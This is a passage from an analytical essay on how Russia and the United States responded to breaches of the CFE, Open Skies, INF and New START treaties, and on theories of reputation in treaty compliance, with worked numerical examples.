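The CFE Treaty of 1990 capped tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact received equal ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks each. Extra limits on the northern and southern flanks restricted where Russia could station forces, even within its own territory. The parties exchanged data every year, inspected each other's bases, and destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

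The CFE treaty's ceilings for two blocs stopped making sense once one bloc had dissolved and its members had begun to join the other. At a summit in 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty with a ceiling for each country. Russia ratified it, but NATO's members refused to do so until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia replied that this promise was not part of the treaty. The three Baltic states joined NATO in 2004 without any ceilings, because they had never joined the original treaty and could not join the adapted one until it entered into force.

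In July 2007 Putin signed a decree suspending the original CFE treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia stopped supplying data, refused inspections and no longer considered itself bound by the ceilings. The treaty has no clause on suspension, but Russia gave the 150 days' notice required for withdrawal and cited exceptional circumstances. Each side was using one commitment to enforce another. Russia's main grievances, NATO's growth and the failure to ratify the adapted version, were not breaches of the treaty it was suspending. The Western governments' grievance about Georgia and Moldova likewise rested mostly on a political promise made alongside the treaty.

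NATO's members kept sending Russia their data for nearly four years, hoping it would return to compliance. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop doing so and would refuse Russian inspections. Its NATO allies in the treaty did the same, as did Georgia and Moldova, making 24 of the 30 parties. They continued to exchange data and inspections with the other parties, and the United States offered to resume full cooperation with Russia if Russia complied. It also promised to tell Moscow voluntarily about any significant change in its forces in Europe.

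Withholding data was a clever answer to the sanctioning problem because it could target one violator without harming the other parties. But the penalty was small, because Russia had satellites and still received some military information under a separate European agreement, the Vienna Document. Most Western armies had also shrunk so far below their ceilings that Moscow had little reason to fear they would exceed them.

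Russia did not resume its participation in the CFE treaty. It stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in March 2015 and gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia left on 7 November 2023, and its Foreign Ministry blamed NATO's enlargement, most recently to Finland. NATO replied that its members could not keep observing a treaty that Russia ignored, and that those who were parties to it intended to suspend it. The American suspension took effect a month later. This time the response affected third parties, because the treaty's limits no longer bound the United States even towards states that had never broken them.

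### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, allows its parties to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory at short notice and take photographs. Any party can obtain the pictures, which matters most to countries without good satellites of their own.

In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said a long, winding Polish flight had disrupted civil air traffic, and that 500 kilometres was ample for such a small area. The State Department found no basis in the treaty for this limit. It also objected to Russia's ban on flights within ten kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty bars flights that close to the border of a country that is not a party. Russia treats the two regions as independent states, but nearly all other countries regard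 them as parts of Georgia, which is a party.

From January 2018, the United States answered Russia's restrictions on Open Skies flights with its own. It limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. It said it would lift these restrictions if Russia did the same. Russia instead closed some of its airfields to overnight stops by American crews. The exchange resembled the feuds that tit-for-tat can produce, although each step was small and nobody was hurt.

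In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly slightly more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad on one flight, but it did not formally repeal the limit or change its position on Georgia. Three months later Trump still announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Pompeo cited both restrictions and Russia's refusal in 2019 of a flight over a large military exercise. He also accused Russia of using its pictures to pick out American infrastructure as targets. That last complaint was not about a breach, because the treaty exists to allow such pictures. Many European governments shared the concern about Kaliningrad but regretted the decision. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

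After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, its allies could still photograph Russia and pass the pictures to Washington, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share the images and to allow flights over American bases in Europe. It called their answers inadequate and announced in January 2021 that it would begin to withdraw. It gave formal notice only in June, after the Biden administration had declined to rejoin, and left on 18 December 2021.

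### New START

New START differed because the United States responded faster and the limits stayed in place after inspections stopped. The treaty, in force from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists these terms and reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020.

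New START inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its bases, arguing that sanctions and closed airspace prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in non-compliance, and on 21 February Putin suspended the treaty. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) justifies the suspension as a response to an American material breach. It cites American missile defences and the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy", which it blames for a fundamental change in Russia's security. Washington called the suspension legally invalid.

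The United States responded within weeks, withholding its half-yearly data on its forces in March 2023. On 1 June it stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were, stopped sharing technical data from missile tests and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department described these steps as lawful and reversible countermeasures. The United States kept to the numerical limits and published its warhead total.

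Both sides kept sharing some information. In late March, Ryabkov said Russia had stopped all exchanges of information under the treaty, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). A day later he said Russia would still announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and the United States did the same. A missile launch without warning could start a war by mistake, and neither government wanted to use that risk to bargain.

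Russia did not readmit inspectors, but both it and the United States promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired. In early 2025 the United States estimated that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections.

### Where matters stood at the end of 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but sent no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

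Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had also reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not. By August no dialogue was under way, and Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives, according to a source cited in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant.

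Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to talk about starting a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). So the year was ending with no binding limit on American or Russian strategic forces, although the two countries still observed several Cold War agreements on preventing accidents (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*).

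### Did the replies come too late?

The dates suggest that, in three of the four disputes, governments hardly tried reciprocity until years had passed. This weakens the simplest explanation for these failures, which is that reciprocity was tried and did not restore compliance.

| Treaty | Start of the disputed conduct | American or Western reply in kind | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Missile tests, 2008 (American account) | Suspension, February 2019 | About 11 years | Treaty ended six months later |
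| CFE | Russian suspension, December 2007 | Data and inspections withheld, November 2011 | About 4 years | Russia stayed out |
| Open Skies | Kaliningrad limit, 2014 | Limits on Russian flights, January 2018 | 3 to 4 years | Further Russian restrictions, then one longer flight |
| New START | Inspectors barred, August 2022 | Data withheld, March 2023 | About 7 months | No inspections, but limits roughly kept |

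The response to the INF breach came too late to deter cheating even in the repeated game, which allows a long delay. With the invented payoffs used earlier and one-year periods, permanent punishment deters cheating only if it starts within six years. A suspension in 2014 would have just met that limit, but the actual suspension came in 2019, five years late. Washington spent most of the delay deciding what to do rather than detecting the breach, since it knew enough to brief Congress about three years after the tests began. Meanwhile Russia finished and deployed the missile, which made the breach harder to reverse, because a government will cancel a test programme more readily than it will scrap a weapon its army already has.

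DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who observed in 1961 that the political and military consequences of a violation are what count once it has been detected. The INF case supports Iklé's point, although it also reflects badly on DiNanno's own side. The Obama administration had reasons to wait. Suspending the treaty would have freed Russia to build the missile openly. The United States had no ground-launched missile ready to match it, and a threat to drop a restraint has little force until the government making it is able to do what the restraint forbids.

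New START suggests that a quick response is not always enough. The United States responded promptly, proportionately and reversibly, but still did not get its inspectors back. I think this was because Russia was applying a linkage penalty, punishing the United States for conduct outside the treaty. Its stated complaint was American hostility during the war in Ukraine. Withholding data from Russia could not outweigh that grievance, and the United States was not going to abandon Ukraine to recover its inspections.

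Yet the numerical limits roughly held for three years after the suspension. Either side could have answered a breach on a large scale by adding warheads to missiles it already had. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia might quickly get ahead if both sides did so. Perhaps each government held back because it feared the other's response, or perhaps neither had planned to exceed the limits before 2026 anyway.

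### Did the parties want to leave anyway?

Some governments may have used breaches as a reason to leave treaties they no longer wanted. Russian leaders were complaining about the INF Treaty before the first alleged test. In February 2007 Putin protested that many other countries, including some near Russia, had missiles of the kind the treaty banned, and his defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. If they believed what they said, Russia had a motive to cheat that a prompt American response might not have removed. Russia could have withdrawn openly, but cheating gave it the missile while the United States remained bound.

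There is similar evidence about Washington. In August 2011, almost three years before the public finding against Russia, John Bolton and Paula DeSutter argued in a newspaper article that the United States should leave the INF Treaty unless other countries joined it. Bolton became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, and Trump announced the withdrawal six months later, although Russia's missile had not changed much in that time.

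However, two administrations spent more than four years asking Russia to comply, and Bolton's views do not explain why NATO endorsed the finding. A breach also makes a treaty less valuable to the victim. DiNanno called INF and Open Skies "one-way agreements", which is how a treaty looks to a state that thinks it alone is complying. His words are equally consistent with a government that had always disliked the treaties and one that would have kept them if Russia had complied.

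Whether a complaint was a pretext depends on whether the complaining state would have stayed if the other had corrected the breach. Russia never offered to destroy the 9M729, so it is unknown whether the United States would then have stayed in the INF treaty. Open Skies came closer to a test, because Russia eased its conduct over Kaliningrad by allowing one extra-long flight, and the United States left anyway. The United States had less to lose than its allies did, since its satellites took better pictures than the treaty allowed and its air force needed money to replace its ageing Open Skies aircraft. The pretext explanation is strongest here, although a full Russian concession would have made a cleaner test.

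Russia's conduct over CFE also supports this. In 2007 and 2008 the United States proposed that NATO countries begin ratifying the adapted treaty in step with Russian withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova. Russia had asked for ratification for years, but it did not accept the package. It also wanted to remove the flank limits on its own territory, which ratification would not have done.

### Had China changed what the limits were worth?

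An arms limit between two states loses value when a third can build the same weapons freely. China never joined the INF Treaty. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told the Senate that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated it if China had been a party. Trump mentioned China alongside Russia when he announced the withdrawal. But China had been building these missiles since the 1990s, so its arsenal better explains why the treaty had become a burden than why the United States left in 2019.

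The timing fits better for New START. The United States extended the treaty in February 2021 without China. That summer, researchers found large new fields of missile silos in the Chinese desert. DiNanno said in 2026 that China was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China (quoted in Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

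China has a little over 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, and it wants the other two to make large cuts first. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher. American planners worry less about China alone than about deterring both China and Russia with a force sized for Russia.

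That is a serious argument against a new ten-year treaty with Russia, but a weaker one against Putin's offer, which would have lasted a year and let either side withdraw at will. Trump told the New York Times in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Distrust may explain the American silence better. DiNanno complained at length that Russia had not honoured its informal promises of 1991 and 1992 to cut short-range nuclear weapons, and Putin was offering another promise that nobody could verify through inspections.

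China has little to do with the CFE and Open Skies treaties, which concern Europe and North America. The third parties that mattered were NATO's new members, some of which were outside the CFE limits, and the US allies that could pass images from Open Skies flights to the United States after it withdrew.

### What evidence would settle it?

The explanations can all be partly true, and they are hard to tell apart from public statements because every government involved had a reason to blame the other side. Internal records would be better evidence, as would actions that are hard to fake.

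| Evidence | If the reply was too late or too weak | If a party already wanted to leave | If third parties had changed the treaty's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian papers on the 9M729 from before 2008 | Officials expected no serious American reply | Officials wanted the missile even if the United States built its own | Officials planned to aim it at states outside the treaty |
| American papers from 2017 and 2018 | A plan to stay if Russia scrapped the missile | A plan to leave whatever Russia did | A plan to stay only if China joined |
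| First deployments after the INF Treaty ended | Against the other party | No clear pattern | Against a third state |
| Reaction to a full remedy | Cooperation resumes | New complaints appear | A demand to include the third state |

Only the deployments are visible so far. The first Typhon launcher that the United States sent abroad went to the Philippines, within reach of China, which supports the third-party explanation. The plans for Germany came three months later and are directed at Russia. The Army probably wanted the missiles for both places, and it is clear without archival evidence that a treaty with only Russia stood in the way of the Asian deployment.

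Lavrov's conditional promise offers another test. If Russia stays near the old limits until the United States exceeds them and then quickly follows, fear that the United States would respond in kind was probably restraining it. If American intelligence finds that Russia was adding warheads first, the promise meant little. But the two governments no longer exchange the data that would let outsiders tell who added warheads first, and each would have reason to accuse the other.

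## How is reputation supposed to make a breach costly?

Reciprocity works only if the victim decides to respond, and in the INF dispute that took about eleven years. A breach can damage the violator's reputation without any such decision, because other states only have to notice it and trust the violator less. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that governments keep agreements partly to protect their reputations, not only because they fear retaliation. According to Thompson's summary, he also pointed out that international institutions are hard to create and replace, so a breach can destroy an institution that would have kept benefiting the violator too.

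Andrew Guzman developed the reputational part of this argument in *Reputation and International Law* (2006) and in his book *How International Law Works* (2008). Other states believe the promises of a state with a good record, so they give more in exchange for them. They refuse to deal with a state that has a bad record, or they demand more from it. Reputation seems well suited to agreements with many parties, because each state would rather let another carry out a punishment that burdens the punisher, while distrusting a state that broke its promise requires no sacrifice.

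Some breaches should not damage a state's reputation. In Guzman's model, observers know what a state gives up by complying. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to accept a sacrifice of up to 30 units, and a state with a bad one to accept up to 10. If complying requires a sacrifice of 5 units, observers expect either kind of state to comply, so neither earns credit for doing so. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. If complying requires a sacrifice of 50 units, observers expect either kind of state to breach, so they learn nothing when one does. They learn from a state's choice only when the sacrifice is between 10 and 30 units.

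When the temptation to breach a security agreement is so strong that everyone expects a breach, the violator's reputation does not suffer. Reputation therefore gives the least protection where the temptation is greatest. Guzman accepts that other interests outweigh the effect of law more often in national security than in trade. Reputation also matters less to a state that expects to make few agreements in future.

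### How much does one breach reveal?

Observers seldom know exactly how tempted a state was, so they have to work with probabilities. Suppose they think A is 80 percent likely to be a reliable type of state, which breaches 5 percent of the time, and 20 percent likely to be an unreliable type, which breaches half the time. Then they see A breach an agreement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new chance that A is reliable:

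(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.14 ≈ 0.29

Out of 100 such states, 80 are reliable and 4 of those breach, while 20 are unreliable and 10 of those breach. Only 4 of the 14 states that breach, or about 29 percent, are reliable.

Observers now see a 37 percent chance that A will breach its next agreement, up from 14 percent. Suppose C is considering a submarine treaty from which it would gain 10 units if A complies and lose 30 if A cheats. Before the breach, C expected to gain 4.4 units from signing. Now it expects to lose 4.9, so it will refuse unless A offers something worth about 5 units more, such as access for inspectors.

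A can regain its reputation, but slowly. It has to comply four times in a row, each time in a situation where an unreliable state would have had a 50 percent chance of cheating, before observers again think it at least 80 percent likely to be reliable.

The damage depends on what observers believed beforehand. If they had been 99 percent sure that A was reliable, one breach would have lowered that only to 91 percent, and they would expect A to cheat 9 percent of the time instead of 5. If they had given A only a 10 percent chance of being reliable, the cheating they expect would also rise only slightly, from 46 to 50 percent. So the threat of a damaged reputation should be strongest for states whose reliability is still somewhat uncertain to others.

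### Excuses, secrets and denials

The fall to 29 percent assumes that everyone knows about the breach and that A has no excuse. The table changes those assumptions one at a time, again with invented numbers.

| What observers learn | Chance of this if A is reliable | Chance of this if A is unreliable | New belief that A is reliable | Value of the submarine treaty to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breached without an excuse | 5% | 50% | 29% | −4.9 |
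| A breached in an emergency | 40% | 60% | 73% | 3.1 |
| A rival accuses A, which denies it | 14% | 50% | 53% | −0.5 |
| Nothing, because A's breach stayed secret | 98.5% | 85% | 82% | 4.8 |

An excuse limits the damage to A's reputation if observers accept that a reliable state might well have done the same. If reliable and unreliable states were equally likely to breach in such an emergency, A's reputation would not change at all.

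The third row assumes that the rival would report 90 percent of real breaches but would also falsely accuse A in 10 percent of the cases where A had complied. The more readily the rival makes false accusations, the less its accusation proves. That is why it mattered that NATO members who wanted to save the INF Treaty still endorsed the American finding that Russia had violated it.

In the last row, other states discover only 30 percent of breaches. A state that cheats without being caught slightly improves its standing, from 80 to 82 percent. Poor monitoring also hurts honest states, since compliance that everyone could verify would have raised A's standing to 88 percent.

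Governments know this and defend themselves when accused. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested how well three kinds of defence work. About 2,800 Americans read one story about an unnamed country whose troops may have invaded a neighbour and another about a government that had imprisoned its opponents. In the invasion story, the government either declined to comment or offered one of the three defences. It blamed separatists, called the rules on military force obsolete, or admitted the attack but said it was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists. Some respondents then read a rebuttal by a United Nations expert body. All respondents rated four possible punishments, including economic sanctions.

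Denial lowered support for punishment by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied), and pleading special circumstances lowered it by roughly a third of one. Calling the law obsolete had no clear effect. The UN's rebuttal cancelled the effect of denial but only part of the effect of pleading special circumstances. A smaller survey of 285 government officials, more than half of them American, produced a similar pattern, although only about 2 percent of the officials Morse and Pratt contacted took part.

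The stories also varied the accused country's past, describing it as either law-abiding or a habitual violator. The special plea's effect on support for punishment was about 50 percent larger than the effect of that record. This fits poorly with a theory in which the record should matter most, though a one-sentence description of an imaginary country is a weak substitute for decades of dealing with a real one.

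Support for sanctions is also closer to retaliation than to reputation, because people may want to punish a state whose promises they still trust. An earlier experiment, reported in *Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt 2022), did ask about future conduct. Its 2,529 American respondents read that a future US government had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. More than 60 percent thought the government likely to break the rules again when it did not respond, compared with 45 percent when it apologised or promised to do better.

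Defending a breach by attacking the treaty body or putting national interests first made respondents expect more violations, but it also persuaded them that the government looked after its citizens. A leader might therefore choose a defence that wins votes at home and harms the country's reputation abroad. However, the respondents were Americans judging their own government, and an apology would presumably be less likely to win over a foreign ministry.

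### How much does reputation explain?

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner accept that concern for reputation can help keep a state to a bargain with one partner. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they are much more doubtful about treaties among many states. They argue that changing circumstances make some treaties obsolete, and that a government may care more about looking tough than about looking law-abiding. Compliance also varies widely between treaties, which they find hard to reconcile with a general concern for reputation. They add that a state may have a separate reputation in each field. Guzman thinks this would strengthen the incentive to comply in some fields and weaken it in others.

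Guzman replies that nobody claims reputation outweighs everything else. If no one expects a state to keep an obsolete treaty, his model already predicts that breaking it won't harm the state's reputation. Compliance should also vary because other incentives vary. A state may respect a border because crossing it would start a war, while a ruler may gain by ignoring a human rights treaty. Reputation can change the decision when those incentives are nearly balanced.

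That answers the logical objection but makes the theory more modest. If reputation changes only close decisions, its importance depends on how many decisions are close. Thompson remarks that Guzman's conclusion is closer to the sceptics' view than one would expect from a book meant to explain compliance by reputation.

Brewster (2009) argues in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that reputation becomes an "error term", the part of a statistical model that absorbs whatever the other variables don't explain. Anyone could then explain any breach or act of compliance by assuming a suitable value for reputation, which is the same circularity that threatens the decision rule as a whole.

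Her example is the American decision in 2002 to raise tariffs on steel in violation of World Trade Organization rules. One could argue from Guzman's theory that this showed contempt for international agreements in general and would hurt the United States in trade, security and human rights talks for many years. One could equally argue that it showed only how the Bush administration treated politically sensitive industries. (Brewster also doubts that governments with a few years in office give full weight to the harm they do to the state's reputation.)

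The objection applies to explanations made after the event, but it does not refute the idea, because the updating example makes predictions that could fail. An unexpected breach should harm a state's reputation more than an expected one, and a breach with a believable excuse should harm it less than one without. To test this, researchers would need to know what observers believed before the breach and what terms they demanded afterwards. If other governments had asked Washington for stricter terms only in steel negotiations after 2002, the narrow reading would be right.

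Such evidence is easier to find for government debt than for arms control, because interest rates reflect what lenders expect. The nearest equivalent in arms control is probably the inspections that a partner demands, although these also depend on how easy the weapons are to hide. Guzman himself called the understanding of reputation "primitive" in 2006 and asked for more empirical work.

### What if the others need the violator?

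Another of Brewster's objections may be the most damaging for arms control. Some agreements need as many members as possible, so shutting out a violator defeats their purpose. If a developed country missed its greenhouse gas target under the Kyoto Protocol, she argues, excluding it from later climate agreements would harm the environment more than the violation had. She applies the same reasoning to threats of exclusion from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a state has cheated on that treaty, the others especially want to keep it under inspection.

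States may lose nothing by distrusting a violator, but acting on that distrust can hurt them. A bank that distrusts one borrower can lend to another, but the United States has no other partner with which to limit Russia's missiles. In 2021 it extended New START with Russia, less than two years after leaving the INF Treaty over Russian cheating. New START had its own inspections and so required less trust, but Russia's bad reputation did not prevent the extension. Other states can still demand stricter terms from a violator, such as closer monitoring, or refuse to deal with it in fields where they need it less. Refusing works as a penalty only if their distrust extends to those fields.

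Human rights treaties pose a further difficulty because reciprocity can't enforce them. No government would threaten to mistreat its own people because another had mistreated its own. Compliance would therefore have to depend more on reputation, but exclusion from future treaties is an odd punishment for a government that tortures prisoners and would be glad to have fewer obligations. In practice, Brewster notes, governments with the worst records are still regularly invited to join new human rights treaties.

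It is also unclear why such governments sign. In an arms treaty, each side gives up weapons in return for the other's restraint, but a state gains little of that kind when another promises to treat its own citizens well. Geisinger and Stein conclude in *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties* (2008) that explaining why states join requires a broader idea of reputation than rational-choice theory allows. In his response, *Formation of Human Rights Treaties, A Response to Alex Geisinger* (Opinio Juris, 2008), Guzman first explains that by reputation he means only a reputation for keeping commitments, which allows a state to make credible promises.

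The distinction is useful because the two kinds of reputation can differ. A state that refuses to join the International Criminal Court breaks no promise, but many people will think worse of it. A state that uses force to stop a genocide without the Security Council's permission may be admired for breaking the law. The narrow definition keeps Guzman's theory clear but leaves out a motive that probably matters to some governments. This is a bigger problem for his claim that the theory covers all international agreements than for his account of security agreements, where the parties do exchange one restraint for another.

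### Does a breach make a state look dangerous?

In a 2002 article, Guzman concluded that international law was unlikely to affect arms agreements or the laws of war, because the stakes were too high. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, thinks Guzman reached that conclusion because he counted only the loss of future treaties as a cost. A state that breaks a security agreement also looks more threatening, and others may respond by forming alliances against it, buying more weapons, or withdrawing informal help, such as votes at the United Nations and permission to fly over their territory.

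Suppose D has never wanted a treaty with A. In Guzman's account, D's opinion of A's promises does A no harm. But if D sees A's 50 extra missiles as a sign that A is planning a war, D may offer B a base. D would then be responding to what it thinks A intends, rather than to doubts about whether A keeps its promises.

The missiles would worry D even if no treaty limited them. Blandford accepts this but argues that the breach itself draws attention to the weapons and suggests that A no longer accepts limits it once agreed to. It also gives other states a focal point, which in game theory is a conspicuous feature that helps people coordinate when they cannot easily agree on what to do. States may disagree about how many missiles are too many, but if a treaty sets the limit at 100, they can all see when A has crossed it.

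His historical cases include the start of the Cold War. He argues that Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped cement a new American-led alliance. It is hard to tell how much the broken promises contributed, because Soviet control of eastern Europe would have alarmed western governments anyway. The same problem arises with Finland, which joined NATO in 2023 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion was illegal, but Finland would have had reason to worry about a lawful invasion nearby too. A better test would compare two similar military build-ups, only one of which broke an agreement.

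The signal also depends on states still respecting the agreement. Blandford concedes that states find it harder to coordinate a defence when they stop treating violations as a guide to who is dangerous, and he discusses the decay of the Treaty of Versailles before the Second World War as an example. The first state to break a respected limit may therefore alarm its neighbours far more than the fifth state to do so.

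## Does a breach in one field harm a state's reputation in others?

Downs and Jones think an established state has segmented reputations, meaning a separate one for each field or treaty. Many writers on international law assume something close to a single reputation, so that breaking a missile treaty would make a state look unreliable in trade, lending and fisheries too. Few breaches would be worth that damage, but Downs and Jones think the assumption is mostly wrong.

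How far a breach in one field harms a state's reputation in others can determine whether the state complies. In the first missile example, A would gain 30 units by cheating but expect to lose 32, including 8 from damage to its reputation. If segmentation halved that damage, the expected loss would fall to 28 and A would cheat.

Downs and Jones point out that the same state often keeps some agreements much better than others. When they wrote, the United States had paid its bills at NATO but was behind on its dues to the United Nations. Officials at each organisation knew about its record at the other, but dealt with it according to its record at their own. If reliability came from national character, a state would be about equally reliable everywhere. If a government instead complied more in the fields it cared about, as a deliberate strategy, other states would notice and judge it field by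 field, and it would have several reputations whether it wanted them or not.

### Why a breach can be informative about one treaty and not another

In this theory, states breach agreements because the burden of complying rises and falls. Chayes and Chayes identified three causes of noncompliance: ambiguous wording, a lack of means, and social or economic change. Downs and Jones point out that each affects some treaties more than others. Policing the trade in endangered species is much harder for the United States, with its size and heavy border traffic, than for Switzerland. A recession may affect a government's loan repayments differently from its compliance with a pesticide agreement.

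States could try to deter even these breaches with harsher penalties, but each expects to need some leeway itself. Some scholars think the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), was weakly enforced because governments knew that high unemployment would sometimes make them want to raise tariffs for a while.

A breach therefore gives observers a reason to revise their opinion of the violator only for other agreements that become more burdensome for the same or a similar reason, and that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

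Suppose state A has three security agreements, and a rebellion at home lowers its payoff from keeping each one by 6 units this year, because A now wants the troops and weapons it promised to do without.

| A's agreement | Net benefit to A in a normal year | Net benefit this year | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border forces, with a small neighbour | 2 | −4 | Breaks it |
| Missiles, with B | 5 | −1 | Breaks it |
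| Submarines, with C | 9 | 3 | Keeps it |

Suppose the neighbour and C hear only about the missiles. The breach shows that A's costs have risen by more than 5 units, so the neighbour can work out that A will break the border agreement too. According to Downs and Jones, the breach should not worry C, because A values the submarine treaty more. A would also keep a whaling treaty worth only 2 units to it, since a rebellion does not make it harder to stop catching whales.

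The conclusion about C holds only if C knows roughly how far A's costs have risen. Suppose C knows only that any rise between 0 and 12 units was equally likely. Before the missile breach, C saw a 25 percent chance of a rise above 9 units, which would make A break the submarine treaty. After the breach, C knows the rise was above 5, so the chance is three in seven, or 43 percent. C still has less to fear than the neighbour, but it should worry at least until the rebellion is over. Downs and Jones therefore overstate the distinction between agreements when they say that a breach is uninformative about more valuable ones.

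Observers also need to know how much A values each agreement, and A has a strong incentive to tell C that the submarine treaty matters most. Downs and Jones concede that their theory requires a lot of information and that governments may not make such fine distinctions. The theory can also become circular, because after any breach someone can say that the violator must have valued the broken agreement less. For example, the United States extended New START after Russia breached the INF Treaty. This fits the theory if Washington believed that Russia valued New START more, but Washington may have extended the treaty simply because it needed Russia as a partner.

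### Which breaches should spread furthest?

Downs and Jones expect breaches of security and trade agreements to damage a state's reputation across the most fields. A war or recession changes the burden of complying with many other agreements, so a state that breaks one agreement under that kind of pressure may soon break others. They expect breaches of environmental and human rights treaties to do less harm to a state's reputation in other fields, although they admit that little is known about how closely the burdens of compliance in different fields rise and fall together. If they are right, reputation should give states a stronger reason to keep security agreements than most others, though states often have more to gain from breaking them too.

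Even so, failing to keep one security commitment may not damage a state's reputation for keeping others. A small number of Haitian security personnel once turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, and an American policymaker lamented the damage to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he then wanted to telephone Germany to reassure it about American protection, since German officials would not have thought that Washington valued the two commitments equally. Trade disputes did not spread to security either. The Western allies fought Yugoslavia together while quarrelling over banana sales.

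One implication is that reputation protects strong states better than weak ones. If A cheats a small neighbour, most of A's other partners can assume that A values them more. If A cheats its most important partner, all the others have reason to worry. This applies when a state can cheat one partner and spare the rest, as it can in trade. A breach of a pollution agreement affects every member, so the damage to the violator's reputation depends on how much it values the agreement as a whole. Poor countries are also at a disadvantage because they tend to have worse compliance records. *Reputation, compliance and development* (Downs and Jones 2004) says that reputation is more often seen as harming these countries than helping them.

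New states, and new regimes that seem to break sharply with the past, are exceptions to segmentation. Downs and Jones compare them to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer but fails to build the website you hired him to make. If you have known him since childhood, you conclude that he overrates his programming, and you still let him look after your house. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and look for someone else to look after it.

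A new state therefore has a strong reason to keep all its early agreements. Its partners will often test it with modest agreements before they risk a valuable one. The reason to keep every agreement weakens as the state's record grows and others learn where it is reliable. They should take longest to learn this in security, because a state may wait many years for an occasion to honour or abandon an ally, whereas its trade partners can observe its conduct all the time.

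### Why sanctions in another field are usually a linkage penalty

Downs and Jones argue that when governments respond to a breach in one field with penalties in another, most of these are linkage penalties, which are meant to coerce the violator. Such sanctions can therefore be consistent with a state having separate reputations in different fields. For example, the states that restricted trade with Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors were not worried that Iraq would fail to deliver its goods.

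The field in which a state cuts cooperation with A helps to distinguish a linkage penalty from a loss of trust. A state that has lost trust in A cuts cooperation where A's next breach would hurt it most, while a state that wants to coerce A cuts cooperation where this will hurt A most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO because of its human rights record. It did not threaten at the same time to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, as it might have done if it had come to doubt China's word in general. Most other countries made no threats.

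Linkage, or punishing a breach in one field with penalties in another, can still deter a breach, but less reliably than a general loss of trust would. Usually only a very large state, or several states acting together, can apply enough pressure, and this is hardest when the violator is powerful. A great power may therefore expect few penalties in other fields if it breaks an arms treaty.

### What Americans and South Koreans expected

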